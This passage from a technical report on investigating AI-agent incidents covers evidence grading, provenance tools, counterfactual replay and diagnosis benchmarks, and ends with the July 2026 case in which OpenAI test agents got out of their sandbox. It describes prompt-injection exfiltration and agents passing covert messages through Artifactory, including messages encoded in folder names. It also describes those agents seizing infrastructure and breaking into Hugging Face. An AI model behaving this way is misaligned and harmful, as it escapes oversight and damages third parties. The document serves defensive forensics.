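The time limits assume that all the clocks agree. When two components exchange messages, the investigator can estimate how far apart their clocks are. Suppose the runtime sends the tool call at 10.300 seconds past 09:14 by its own clock, and the gateway logs its arrival at 10.100. A call cannot arrive before it leaves, so the gateway's clock must be at least 0.2 seconds behind. The gateway's acknowledgement leaves at 10.500 by the gateway's clock and arrives at 10.820 by the runtime's, so the gateway's clock is at most 0.32 seconds behind. After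 correcting for this, the investigator still has 0.12 seconds of uncertainty. If two events are closer together than that, she should leave them unordered unless a message between them shows which happened first.

### Grading each link

A finished timeline can look equally solid all the way along even if half of it is guesswork. To prevent this, the investigator can give every link one of three grades:

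- **Confirmed:** the two records share a value that no other event would plausibly have produced.
- **Inferred:** the records fit the link, but they also fit some other explanation, which she writes beside it.
- **Missing:** something must have connected the two events, but she has no record of it. She notes which component should have had one.

Suppose Dana's company has trace identifiers and stored model responses but did not save the model's inputs. The chain from the sent email back to the supplier would look like this:

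| Link | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call `t57` produced message `o9005` | The mail server's span has the tool gateway's span `e5` as its parent | Confirmed |
| The attachment was the price list | Both files have the hash `7be1c4` | Confirmed |
| Model response `m302` requested the call | The stored response contains call number `t57` | Confirmed |
| The model had read Northway's email | The retrieval service returned it in the same trace six seconds earlier | Inferred |
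| The passage in the email caused the request | Of the documents returned, only this email contains the outside address | Inferred |
| The email came from Northway's account | The mail gateway's log has its number, `4471`, and a passed sender check | Confirmed |
| A particular person wrote the passage | None | Missing |

The entry point is the mail gateway's delivery of message `4471` at 09:02:11. The conclusion that this email caused the leak depends on both inferred links. If the investigator is 90% sure of the first link, and 90% sure of the second given the first, she should be only 81% sure of both.

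Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, notes that investigators observe only the results of an event, and he recommends weighing the evidence under competing explanations. For the price list, the chat log is strong evidence against the main rival explanation, that Dana asked for the email. The matching hash does not help decide between the explanations, because the attachment would have the same hash under both.

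The system in *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which restricts agents, also traces a tool's arguments back to their sources. It labels any source it cannot find as "unknown" and treats it as hostile. That is a sensible default for software that blocks actions, but an investigator who did the same would be treating a gap in the logs as evidence of an attack.

### Finding the function call with Origin

Sometimes investigators can tell from the logs which part of the system an attack entered, but not which operation let it in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, a tool for this problem. The paper's main example is GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that researches a question on the web and in the user's own documents and writes a report. One user received a report with false information.

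The analyst began with the program's *trajectory log*, a record of an agent's steps, which included the research plan, the web pages visited and the requests to the model. From these, the analyst could rule out a model error and altered web pages, leaving a poisoned document in the user's knowledge base as the remaining explanation. But a knowledge base can hold hundreds of documents, and the trajectory log did not record the function call that had loaded the bad one. If another log has that call's arguments, the analyst can use them to identify the file to delete. If not, the analyst can at least tell the developers where to add a logging statement.

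The analyst therefore applied *taint analysis* to the source code, following data from the calls that could bring in outside content to the places where it ended up. This produced 1,895 candidate calls. Removing those on paths that did not fit the log left 1,518, a reduction of only 20%. To check one candidate, `loader.load()`, the analyst had to find out what `loader` was, read the code for each type of file, and guess the developer's intention from the name of the surrounding function. Checking them all would have taken hours.

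Origin builds a graph with two layers. The lower layer contains the program's variables and the flows of data between them. The upper layer contains its functions, and each function connects to the variables it uses. Origin sorts the functions into *regions* according to their job in the agent:

| Region | What its functions do |
|---|---|
| Perceiving | Receive input that the program did not ask for, such as a user's question |
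| Planning and acting | Handle the model's replies, call tools and fetch web pages |
| Recalling and reflecting | Read and write memory and knowledge bases |
| Prompt kitchen | Assemble the text that the model receives |
| Unknown | Do other work, such as reading settings |

To start the sorting, developers label the functions that exchange data with an outside source, such as a website, or an internal one, such as a memory database. They do this once for each program. Origin carries these labels along the data flows and applies nine rules to choose each function's region. For example, a function that only reads from an internal source and does not assemble prompts belongs to recalling and reflecting. Between 2.4% and 8.9% of functions in the tested programs received a label, but GPT-Researcher's developers would have to examine 353 of its 607 functions to find the 41 to label.

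An analyst can then ask a question about regions instead of variables. For the false report, it was:

`CHECK (PK DEPENDS_ON RR) AND (PA DEPENDS_ON PK)`

The first query checked whether data from the knowledge base (RR) could reach a prompt (PK), and whether data from that prompt could reach an action (PA). It returned 135 functions. The analyst used their names and the user's description to identify the call that wrote the PDF report and the call that loaded local files. A second query, for paths between those two calls, returned four. One matched the incident, and its first call, `loader.load()`, was the entry point.

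Cai and colleagues applied Origin to eight incidents in five programs, covering indirect prompt injection and poisoned memory or documents. An analyst found the correct entry point in all eight, using two queries in five incidents and four in the other three. The region queries returned between 6.5% and 36% of the variables in the full graph, which left the analyst less to inspect but may not have reduced the time needed by the same proportion. Three existing tools, Joern, CodeQL and Pysa, failed to trace the data even when given the correct start and end points, although Pysa partly succeeded in one incident.

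Region assignments were less reliable than the final results, with precision and recall ranging from 0.70 to 0.88 across the programs. A query could miss the true entry point if a function was assigned to the wrong region, although this did not happen in the eight incidents.

Three incidents involved Quivr, a chat program with a memory and a knowledge base. In one, an attacker's chat message entered the memory, and a later session retrieved it and gave another user a false answer. The analyst traced each session separately and joined the traces through the database table that both sessions used. The attacker could also have written to that table directly, but the analyst judged this unlikely because it would have required several sets of secrets. The analyst therefore inferred the last link back to the chat interface.

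Origin covers programs whose source code fixes the order of the agent's steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents such as OpenClaw, whose model chooses the next step at run time, because the source code alone cannot show which tool brought in the harmful text. Their method worked on SWE-agent, a coding agent that runs in a loop, but the entry point and the harmful effect were both outside the loop. Dana's assistant chooses its own tools, so her company would have to rely on records from the run.

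### Replaying the run without the suspected input

A better log could confirm that the model had read Northway's email, but the investigator has to run the task again without the passage in question to find out whether it caused the tool call. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that claims about what made an agent act should rest on such tests rather than on reading the transcript. They propose restoring the system to a point just before the decision, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting it continue.

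For the price list, the investigator would restore the moment before response `m302` and run the model many times with the passage and many times without it. Several details affect whether the comparison is fair:

- **What to remove.** Without the whole email, the assistant could not answer Dana's question at all. The investigator should replace only the passage, with harmless text of the same length, so that a shorter input cannot explain the difference.
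- **Where to start.** *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which describes a method for improving what agents keep in their inputs, warns that a rerun of the whole task may diverge for unrelated reasons. It holds the earlier steps fixed and changes one decision's input.
- **What to compare with.** The original run is not a sufficient control, because restarting an agent can itself change the outcome. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a *paired placebo*, in which they replay the agent's original action through the same process as the altered one. Of 143 recorded runs that they restarted five times each, 40 did not repeat their original outcome reliably enough for use in the benchmark.
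- **Which tools to connect.** The email tool has to be a simulation, or every repeat could send the price list out again.

If the input contains many suspicious passages, software can help choose which to remove first. In one case in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), an agent received an email with an instruction to send a customer's address data to an outsider, and the paper's method scored the sentence containing that instruction highest. *AttriGuard* (2026) uses a related test as a defence, checking before a tool call whether the agent would still make the call if untrusted content could supply facts but not steer the agent.

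In a long run, the investigator may also need to find the step that committed the agent to the harmful outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) makes the agent take each decision again from the same starting point and measures how often the outcome changes. An early, irrelevant decision can appear to matter because the agent also repeats all the later ones. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a fresh decision still makes a clear difference. The method found the right step in artificial examples with a known answer, but Shah did not validate it on real incidents.

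### How many repeats are enough

Suppose the assistant obeys the passage 40% of the time and never sends the price list when the passage is absent. The investigator does not know this and has to infer it from repeated runs. The last column gives the chance that all the harmful runs would be ones that included the passage if the passage made no difference.

| Runs of each version | Harmful runs with the passage | Harmful runs without it | Chance of this split by luck |
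|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 22% |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 8 | 0 | 0.16% |

With five runs of each version, two harmful runs could fall among the ten in 45 ways. Ten of those ways put both harmful runs in the version with the passage, so chance alone would produce that split 22% of the time. Ten runs of each version would be reasonable evidence, and 20 would be strong. If the assistant obeyed the passage only one time in 20, the investigator would need about 100 runs of each version to expect five harmful ones, and chance alone would put all five in the version with the passage about 3% of the time.

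After 20 harmless runs without the passage, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The investigator should therefore keep the grade "inferred" and write the test result beside it. The test shows that the passage makes the harmful call much more likely, but it can't prove that the passage caused the call in the original run, which happened only once.

### Why a replay may not match the original

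Repeating a replay more times helps account for random variation, but it doesn't correct a replay that starts from the wrong conditions. Model services can give different answers to the same input even at a *temperature* of zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Shah attributes this partly to services processing several customers' requests together. A model on the investigator's own machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, replayed exactly.

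The model may also have changed since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that providers can update a model without telling anyone, and they list how to verify which version answered as an open problem. Even if the current model ignores Northway's passage in all 20 runs, the one that Dana's assistant used in the morning may have been more susceptible to it.

Outside data can disappear as well. If the order record has changed since the incident, the investigator can give the model the old tool result, provided the log contains it. But with the passage removed, the model may make a tool call that the original run didn't, and the log will have no result to return.

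A snapshot can look complete but omit state needed to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. Restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states but differed from the original run in nine when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshot did not include the position of the random-number generator, and once the researchers saved and restored it, all the copies matched the original. An investigator who only compared copies with each other would have missed the fault. The test used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final results were the same in every case, so it does not show how much such errors would change a real agent's behaviour.

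Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar problem in 71 old failures from AppWorld, an environment where agents use simulated apps. They reran the recorded code without calling the model again. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the difference came from the text of login tokens. When they compared only the database changes and test results, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 matched with the resets.

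An investigator therefore has to decide which differences matter. A changed token may not affect whether a file left the company, but a model could react to any text in its input. Liu and Lu also found one pair of replays that passed every check and then wrote different database rows after an identical request for a password-reset code. Before relying on a removal test, the investigator should replay the unaltered run and report how often it matches the original.

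### Tracing forward to other sessions

Northway's email remained in the company's mail after Dana's session ended, and the assistant could have retrieved it for anyone with access. The investigator now searches in the direction of time. Suppose she finds the following:

- The retrieval service returned message `4471` in four other sessions.
- In one of them, the assistant sent the price list to the same outside address for Luis, another buyer.
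- In two, it only answered the user's question.
- In the fourth, it answered and also saved a summary of the email to its memory, which three later sessions read.

Eight sessions, including Dana's, had contact with the email or its summary, and two of them leaked the price list. Searching only for the message number would have missed the last three sessions, which read the summary but never retrieved the email. NeuroTaint, an auditing tool described in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), avoids this problem because it saves the history of stored content and restores it when an agent later retrieves that content. Without such a history, the investigator would have to compare the wording of memory items with the email and grade any match as inferred.

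She should also search for the outside address, the price list's hash and the text of the passage. These searches do not depend on the message number, so they can find a second email that carried the same attack. If that email arrived a week earlier, the company has an earlier entry point and more sessions to check.

Contact with the email does not prove harm, and treating every later action in the eight sessions as suspect could undo a lot of legitimate work. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay* describes Taser, a recovery system that has the same problem with files. Taser follows dependencies from the detection points to find the file operations that an intrusion affected, and it is meant to remove their effects without losing current work. For agents, Wang and colleagues suggest quarantining contaminated sources, invalidating memory items and replaying tasks from a safe checkpoint,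 but they find that most systems still stop at detecting or blocking.

Dana's company can remove the email from the retrieval service, delete the summary and check the answers from the three later sessions. The company would need records from Northway to find out who wrote the passage.

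## How accurately tools and models diagnose incidents from logs

Working back through logs by hand can take hours, so some investigators now give the logs to a language model, as METR and Hugging Face did after the July 2026 incident. Researchers have tested models and specialised tools on recorded failures and attacks. Scores range from below 10% to above 90%, partly because the tests measure different things and some use much easier cases.

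### Four measures of a diagnosis

A test can measure whether a tool names the faulty component, finds the decisive step, recovers the chain of events, or cites records that support its findings. Suppose two tools examine the price-list attack, and the company has stored the model's inputs and responses. The correct chain has five events: the delivery of Northway's email, its retrieval, the model's response, the tool call and the outgoing message.

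| Measure | Correct answer | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty component | Model service | Correct | Correct |
| Decisive step | Response `m302` | Wrong (an earlier response) | Correct |
| Chain of events | Five events | Finds three | Finds all five |
| Supporting records | One for each event | Correct for all three | Correct for two of the five |

Tool A would get full marks on a test that scored only whether it named the right component, but it would send the investigator to the wrong step. Tool B's account is entirely true, but the outgoing message it cites as proof that the model read Northway's email shows only what the company sent. If Tool B's guess had been wrong, its citations would have looked much the same.

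Chance also affects accuracy scores. In a trace with five components and 30 steps, a random guess would name the right component one time in five and the right step one time in 30.

### Components and steps in agent traces

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The algorithm-generated runs average nine steps, and the hand-crafted ones average 29. Each run's label identifies the earliest step at which a correct action would have made the run succeed, and the agent that took that step.

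*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 182 of these runs. The table shows how often each method found the exact step.

| Method | Algorithm-generated (124 runs) | Hand-crafted (58 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the whole run at once | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| CHIEF, which builds a graph of causes from the log | 39.8% | 24.1% |
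| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

ReCast passes a run through an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and takes the model's internal numerical state at each step instead of prompting it for a judgment. A small network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs from other sources, then uses that state to score each step.

Larger models have scored higher with a plain prompt. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra on algorithm-generated runs and 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 on hand-crafted ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs, and one run in the smaller set changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. Because the sets would cover only about half the benchmark, it isn't clear that these models would beat ReCast on the same cases.

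In their results for the hand-crafted runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1% of the time but found the right step only 35.7% of the time.

ReCast scored highest, 91.4%, on Who&When Pro. According to *CatchBench* (2026), that benchmark contains 12,326 runs into which researchers inserted an error. ReCast had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and random guessing was right 25.7% of the time. On naturally occurring failures in a third benchmark, TraceElephant, ReCast found the exact step in 35.7% of runs by one agent system and 27.0% by another. An investigator could still use it to shortlist steps, since the right one was among its top five choices in 78.0% of the first system's runs.

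The labels themselves are open to dispute. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it two steps later. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive step is the invention if correcting it would have saved the task. Under TraceElephant's, it is the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. Chen, Wang and colleagues, who built TraceElephant, had experts label its 220 failures independently and then settle disagreements together (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026). Agreement between the experts' first labels was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) responds to this ambiguity with a benchmark that keeps several expert perspectives on each failure.

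TRAIL, also from 2025, requires a tool to give the location and kind of every error in a run. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes TRAIL's data as 148 traces with 1,987 spans, in which people marked 841 errors of 21 kinds. That paper scores locations by the share of marked errors that a tool finds, while *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) scores them by the share of a tool's reported errors that are correct. A tool that reports one error, correctly, in a trace with ten would score 10% by the first method and 100% by the second, so 2026 results can be ranked together only if they use the same method.

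*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested whether models beat a rule that ignores the trace's content and always chooses the middle step as the error. On 143 TRAIL traces, the rule was right 10% of the time for research tasks and 3% for programming tasks. GPT-4o came within two steps of the marked error in 18% of traces but never chose the exact step. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models, but the rule is a useful baseline for new tools.

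Who&When, TRAIL and TraceElephant consist entirely of tasks that went wrong without an attacker. The price-list attack would not count as a failed task, because Dana got her answer. The benchmarks' scores also aren't comparable with Origin's results, because an analyst chose Origin's queries.

### Binding findings to records

The benchmarks above give full credit for a lucky guess. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured whether the evidence available to a model justified its answer.

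Yun and colleagues used saved runs of agents in AgentDojo's simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agent had to explain its action and list the inputs it relied on by short identifiers such as `in-3`. In one run, the agent read a bill and cited `in-3` before sending money to the account number on the bill. A separate table linked `in-3` to the bill. They call this link between an identifier and a record a *binding*.

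For each of 64 cases, a model had to answer three questions about a value such as the account number:

1. Did it appear in the user's request?
2. Which earlier records contained it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

The third answer comes from combining two sets:

J = H ∩ m(B)

H is the set of earlier records that contain the value, B is the list of identifiers the agent cited, and m is the table that maps identifiers to records. The symbol ∩ keeps only records in both sets. Without the table, a reader can see that the bill contains the account number and that the agent cited `in-3`, but can't tell that `in-3` is the bill. The justified answer is then "insufficient evidence", even if the bill is the obvious guess.

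GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered with and without the table. These are the results for the third question:

| Answers, out of 64 | Luna, no table | Luna, with table | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified by the evidence supplied | 38 | 49 | 26 | 49 |
| Matched the complete record | 43 | 49 | 46 | 49 |
| Made an unsupported claim | 21 | 9 | 28 | 9 |

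Without the table, Sonnet found every earlier record that contained the value, so it had no trouble reading the logs. But it named a source in 26 of the 28 cases that could not be settled without the table. A test that checked only the answer would have marked 22 of those 26 correct, because Sonnet had named the right source. Luna made 21 unsupported claims in the same 28 cases, and 12 of them were right.

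In 11 cases, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer, so agreement between them did not show that an answer was supported. Replacing the identifiers with random labels reduced Luna's unsupported claims in the 28 cases from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. In a separate test, adding the agent's own explanation to the tool log did not help the models find which records contained the value. Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

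An ordinary program that matched text and looked up identifiers gave the answer the evidence justified in all 64 cases, with or without the table. Even with the table, each model gave 15 unjustified answers.

The runs came from an earlier prompt-injection experiment with three small models. Of 696 planned runs, 694 finished. Yun and colleagues used fixed rules about what the user had authorised to class 23 as incidents and 394 as non-incidents, and left 277 (40%) unresolved. At least five of the 23 incidents happened in runs where no attack text reached the agent, so the count does not measure how often attacks succeeded. Only three incidents had records linking the first unauthorised action to an earlier input that could have been its source.

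Yun and colleagues also tried to test whether a suspected input had caused an incident by removing it and rerunning the task, but only one case qualified. The incident did not recur in two runs with the input or in two runs without it. With so few runs, the experiment could not show whether the input had mattered.

In later tests with published attack texts, four of 54 runs led to incidents that qualified for source analysis. In all four, the agent's list of inputs for the first unauthorised action left out the one that carried the attack, so an investigator who relied on that list would have missed it. The main study covers only 13 tasks in one simulated bank and involved no human investigators. It also removed the tables deliberately, so it does not measure how often real logs lack them.

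### Investigations of ordinary system logs

Models and tools have done better on conventional attacks, where they look for malware, stolen accounts and suspicious connections. *SherAgent* describes the largest practical trial. Its tool works backward from an alert, using a model to fill in query templates, discard irrelevant results and choose what to search next. The tool succeeded in 92.2% of test investigations, 31.1 percentage points above the model-based tool a large internet company already used. Each investigation took under four minutes and cost less than $0.10.

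The company then used the new tool on 53,849 real alerts. Staff checked ten cases a day, 980 in total, and found that more than 96% were successful. These checks were important because the older tool had written plausible accounts of events that never happened, and an audit had found that its success rate was 64.7%, well below the rate it reported.

In a study with ten security practitioners, SherAgent saved about 10 to 20 minutes per case. *SherAgent* reports the same range for the total time an analyst spends on a serious alert, so either the tool saves nearly all of that time or the estimate of the saving is rough.

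SherAgent can also work around missing records. In one case, a downloaded text file was renamed as a Python script, but the log had no record of Python running it. SherAgent found the renaming in a command and inferred that Python had run the script. An investigator should grade that link "inferred", even if the final report presents it as fact.

Finding traces of an attack is easier than assigning them to the correct stage of the attack. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, tested ANCHOR on six public datasets of simulated attacks from DARPA, the US defence research agency. ANCHOR gives a model records of what is normal on the machines being investigated, along with its own earlier high-confidence findings. Overall, it recovered 54 of 84 known traces, such as file names and network addresses, but assigned only 31 to the correct stage. On the two Android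 datasets, it recovered 10 of 32.

Using the same language model on one dataset, ANCHOR recovered 14 of 16 traces and an earlier system, OCR-APT, recovered seven. OCR-APT had no record of normal activity, and its published reports described routine monitoring commands as an attacker's reconnaissance.

Other models are prone to the same mistake. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2025 on 51 attack and harmless scenarios. In one part of the test, all five models flagged all five attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless sections of log. GPT-5 flagged 12, or 8%, a rate that would still overwhelm investigators in a company where attacks are rare. The models did worst at spotting an attacker's moves from one machine to another; the best model found seven of 19. Larger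 models were not consistently better than smaller ones. Newer models may do better than any of the five.

Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, reduced the amount of log text before giving it to a model. Fixed queries pulled out suspicious events, and a search step selected the most relevant ones for each question. Across 17 malware scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 found an average of 94% of the correct answers, DeepSeek V3 found 89%, and Llama 3.1, run locally, found 81%. The researchers had developed the queries for the kinds of attack tested, so a new kind would need new queries.

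### Which results apply to AI agents

These high scores probably would not hold for attacks like the one on the price list. Malware leaves unusual programs, files and connections, while Dana's assistant used a permitted tool in a normal way. SherAgent could plausibly trace a harmful script to a coding agent's process, but operating-system logs would not show which sentence prompted the agent to write it.

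Logs from AI agents are also more dangerous for a model to read, because they can contain an attacker's instructions. Those instructions are often the most important evidence in an agent investigation, so the model has to read them without following them. Zheng, He and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates ANCHOR's model, and Anand and colleagues did not test attacks designed to deceive the models.

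Some of the methods should still be useful. A company can record what its agents normally do, as ANCHOR does for machines, so that a model doesn't flag every outgoing email as theft. It can also filter the logs before passing them to a model, although a filter built around known malware would have removed every trace of the price-list attack. People should check a sample of the results, because a model can just as easily produce a convincing but false explanation when the incident involves agents.

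### Do identifiers and labels improve accuracy?

None of these studies gave investigators the same incidents with and without trace IDs, or with and without origin labels, so none directly measured how much either one improves a diagnosis. Three narrower comparisons come close.

In Yun and colleagues' experiment, both models gave more justified answers when they had a table linking identifiers to records. This is the best evidence that identifiers help, but the table mostly helped by making findings checkable. The number of answers matching the complete record rose by only six for Luna and three for Sonnet.

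Chen and colleagues removed information from TraceElephant's traces to test how fuller records affect diagnosis. An agent that could search the trace then tried to name the faulty component and the decisive step.

| Information supplied | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the task, agent settings and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without each step's inputs | 56% | 19% |
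| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Missing inputs made finding the step less accurate, and had a smaller effect on finding the component. This is a reason to store the text that a model receives, which OpenTelemetry omits by default. Letting the investigating agent rerun parts of the task raised its score for finding the step only from 30% to 33%.

Cadet and colleagues compared their full system with a version that received only alerts from an intrusion detector. That version could not identify the affected users, because the alerts contained no login records. Adding another log can therefore supply facts that cannot be inferred from the first.

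A direct test of trace IDs would give the same investigators the same logs twice, once with the IDs removed, and score their answers on all four measures. The IDs would probably help most in reconstructing the chain of events. They might help little in identifying the decisive step, since the price-list trace has the same shape whether Dana or Northway's email caused the message. Origin labels could help with that step, but only a test with some wrong or missing labels would show how often they mislead investigators. The test should also include an ordinary program that joins records by exact match, because Yun and colleagues' program made no mistakes on a task where both models did.

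## Joining records across companies: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the diagnosis benchmarks, an investigator has the records of one system. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, each held part of the evidence of one attack. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, and neither company knew at first that the other's records concerned the same events.

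The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They worked in isolated environments with no direct internet access but could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, where they found credentials for Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

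### Alerts that nobody connected

Alerts fired at both companies, unlike in the price-list attack, where every log looked normal. But people missed how the alerts were connected and what they meant.

| Date | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | A monitoring tool reports a network scan. Responders link it to ExploitGym but let the test continue. |
| 4–5 July | OpenAI | Artifactory fails under heavy agent activity. Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it. |
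| 7 July | OpenAI | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt Artifactory. |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Agents get into production systems. Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The company discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI | The company asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data. |
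| 19 July | OpenAI | A new alert leads responders to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | Both | The companies find that their investigations overlap. |

OpenAI had much of the relevant information before the intrusion began. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The responders of 27 June also discovered the board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a takeover. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Yet OpenAI reports that its incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. A rebuilt Artifactory came online early on 6 July, and within 47 hours agents used it to reach the internet again.

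Hugging Face's alerts had a similar problem. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary on an IT company's blog, says that several monitoring tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts' priority was too low and nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that correlating such signals revealed the compromise. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

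OpenAI now uses models to monitor its agents' written reasoning, and it claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made that assessment after it knew what to look for, so the claim is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar incident would be.

### How the companies found the connection

The 19 July alert concerned unusual requests from accounts associated with Artifactory, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. While following it up, OpenAI's investigators found that agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which the report calls Organization 1. The files that responders had preserved from this account included credentials for Hugging Face.

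On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials *rotated* (replaced so that the old ones stop working). Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them in response to the intrusion into its own systems. It also reported that OpenAI's Artifactory hostname (the service's network name) and the same Organization 1 account had appeared in its investigation.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, treats the reply about the credentials as the moment when OpenAI realised what had happened. OpenAI is more cautious. It considered a common cause possible because of the credentials, and more likely because of the hostname and the account. That caution makes sense, because two of the three matches could have had another explanation:

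| Value found by both companies | Could it have matched by coincidence? |
|---|---|
| Two Hugging Face credentials | Possibly. Two attackers can steal or find the same credential, and the agents had found 14 others in a public dataset. |
| The Organization 1 account | Possibly. Its login details had also leaked onto the public internet. |
| OpenAI's Artifactory hostname | Unlikely. It belonged to an internal service that an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use. |

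An investigator could reasonably grade the link "inferred" based on the credentials alone and "confirmed" based on all three. The link also depended on preserving the files in the outside account. If OpenAI's responders had deleted them without keeping copies, they would have lost the credentials that prompted the call.

The companies could have made the connection sooner. They were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, and Hugging Face's public disclosure did not list any hostnames or accounts that OpenAI could have searched for in its own logs. If the companies had shared these details privately on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before 19 July, when agents took over more of its own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. Sharing them then would not have protected Hugging Face, because the intrusion had ended on 13 July.

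### A credential that many agents shared

Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared an Artifactory credential by design, so the credential did not identify which agent had made a request. Agents could also use it to post on the message board without exploiting any flaw, so Artifactory would probably have accepted those requests.

OpenAI lists poor attribution of models' network activity among the risks that its controls were supposed to reduce. On 5 and 6 July it removed the shared credential from new workloads. Agents then found another way to post messages, by encoding them in folder names. According to METR, the permissions needed to install packages were enough to create these folders, and Artifactory did not keep one user's activity separate from another's.

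Many messages contained a name, but the agents had chosen those names themselves. METR's investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. The investigators had to search the agents' transcripts for the action that created a message to find out which agent had written it.

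### How Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion

Hugging Face published its fullest account, the technical timeline *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The company recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. By noze's daily counts, 7,677 of them, or 44%, took place on 11 July.

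Most of this evidence did not come from Hugging Face's own systems. The agents had taken over a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running code, which another organisation had set up with a cloud provider. They used it as a base for the attack, and it had no direct network connection to Hugging Face's internal systems. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which reproduces parts of the original, describes how the company made the join:

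1. While working to stop the intrusion, staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox.
2. They matched the entries to commands and to answers that the agents had submitted to the test.
3. They compared these actions with Hugging Face's own logs from its dataset-processing machines and its programming interface.
4. They used an open model, GLM-5.2, to decode most of the material that the agents had encrypted.

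An action recorded in both sets of logs is well supported, but the evidence for an action recorded only in the sandbox's log comes from a machine that the agents controlled. Hugging Face claims only to have reconstructed the actions it could recover.

The encryption hid possible join keys. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found a quarter as many exposed secrets as Hugging Face found after decoding. An investigator could therefore have searched for a known credential in a log that contained it and found nothing.

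Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which avoided the blocks and kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face estimates that the models did in hours what would usually take days.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, describes how outside researchers reassembled over 80,000 pieces of attack material from public web links. Some of it referred to Hugging Face's internal network and some to OpenAI's Artifactory, so the researchers could connect the two companies without either one's logs. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings, but it had not known about this set of links, which had stayed public for more than two months.

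### What METR and Redwood could examine

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR describes two main sources:

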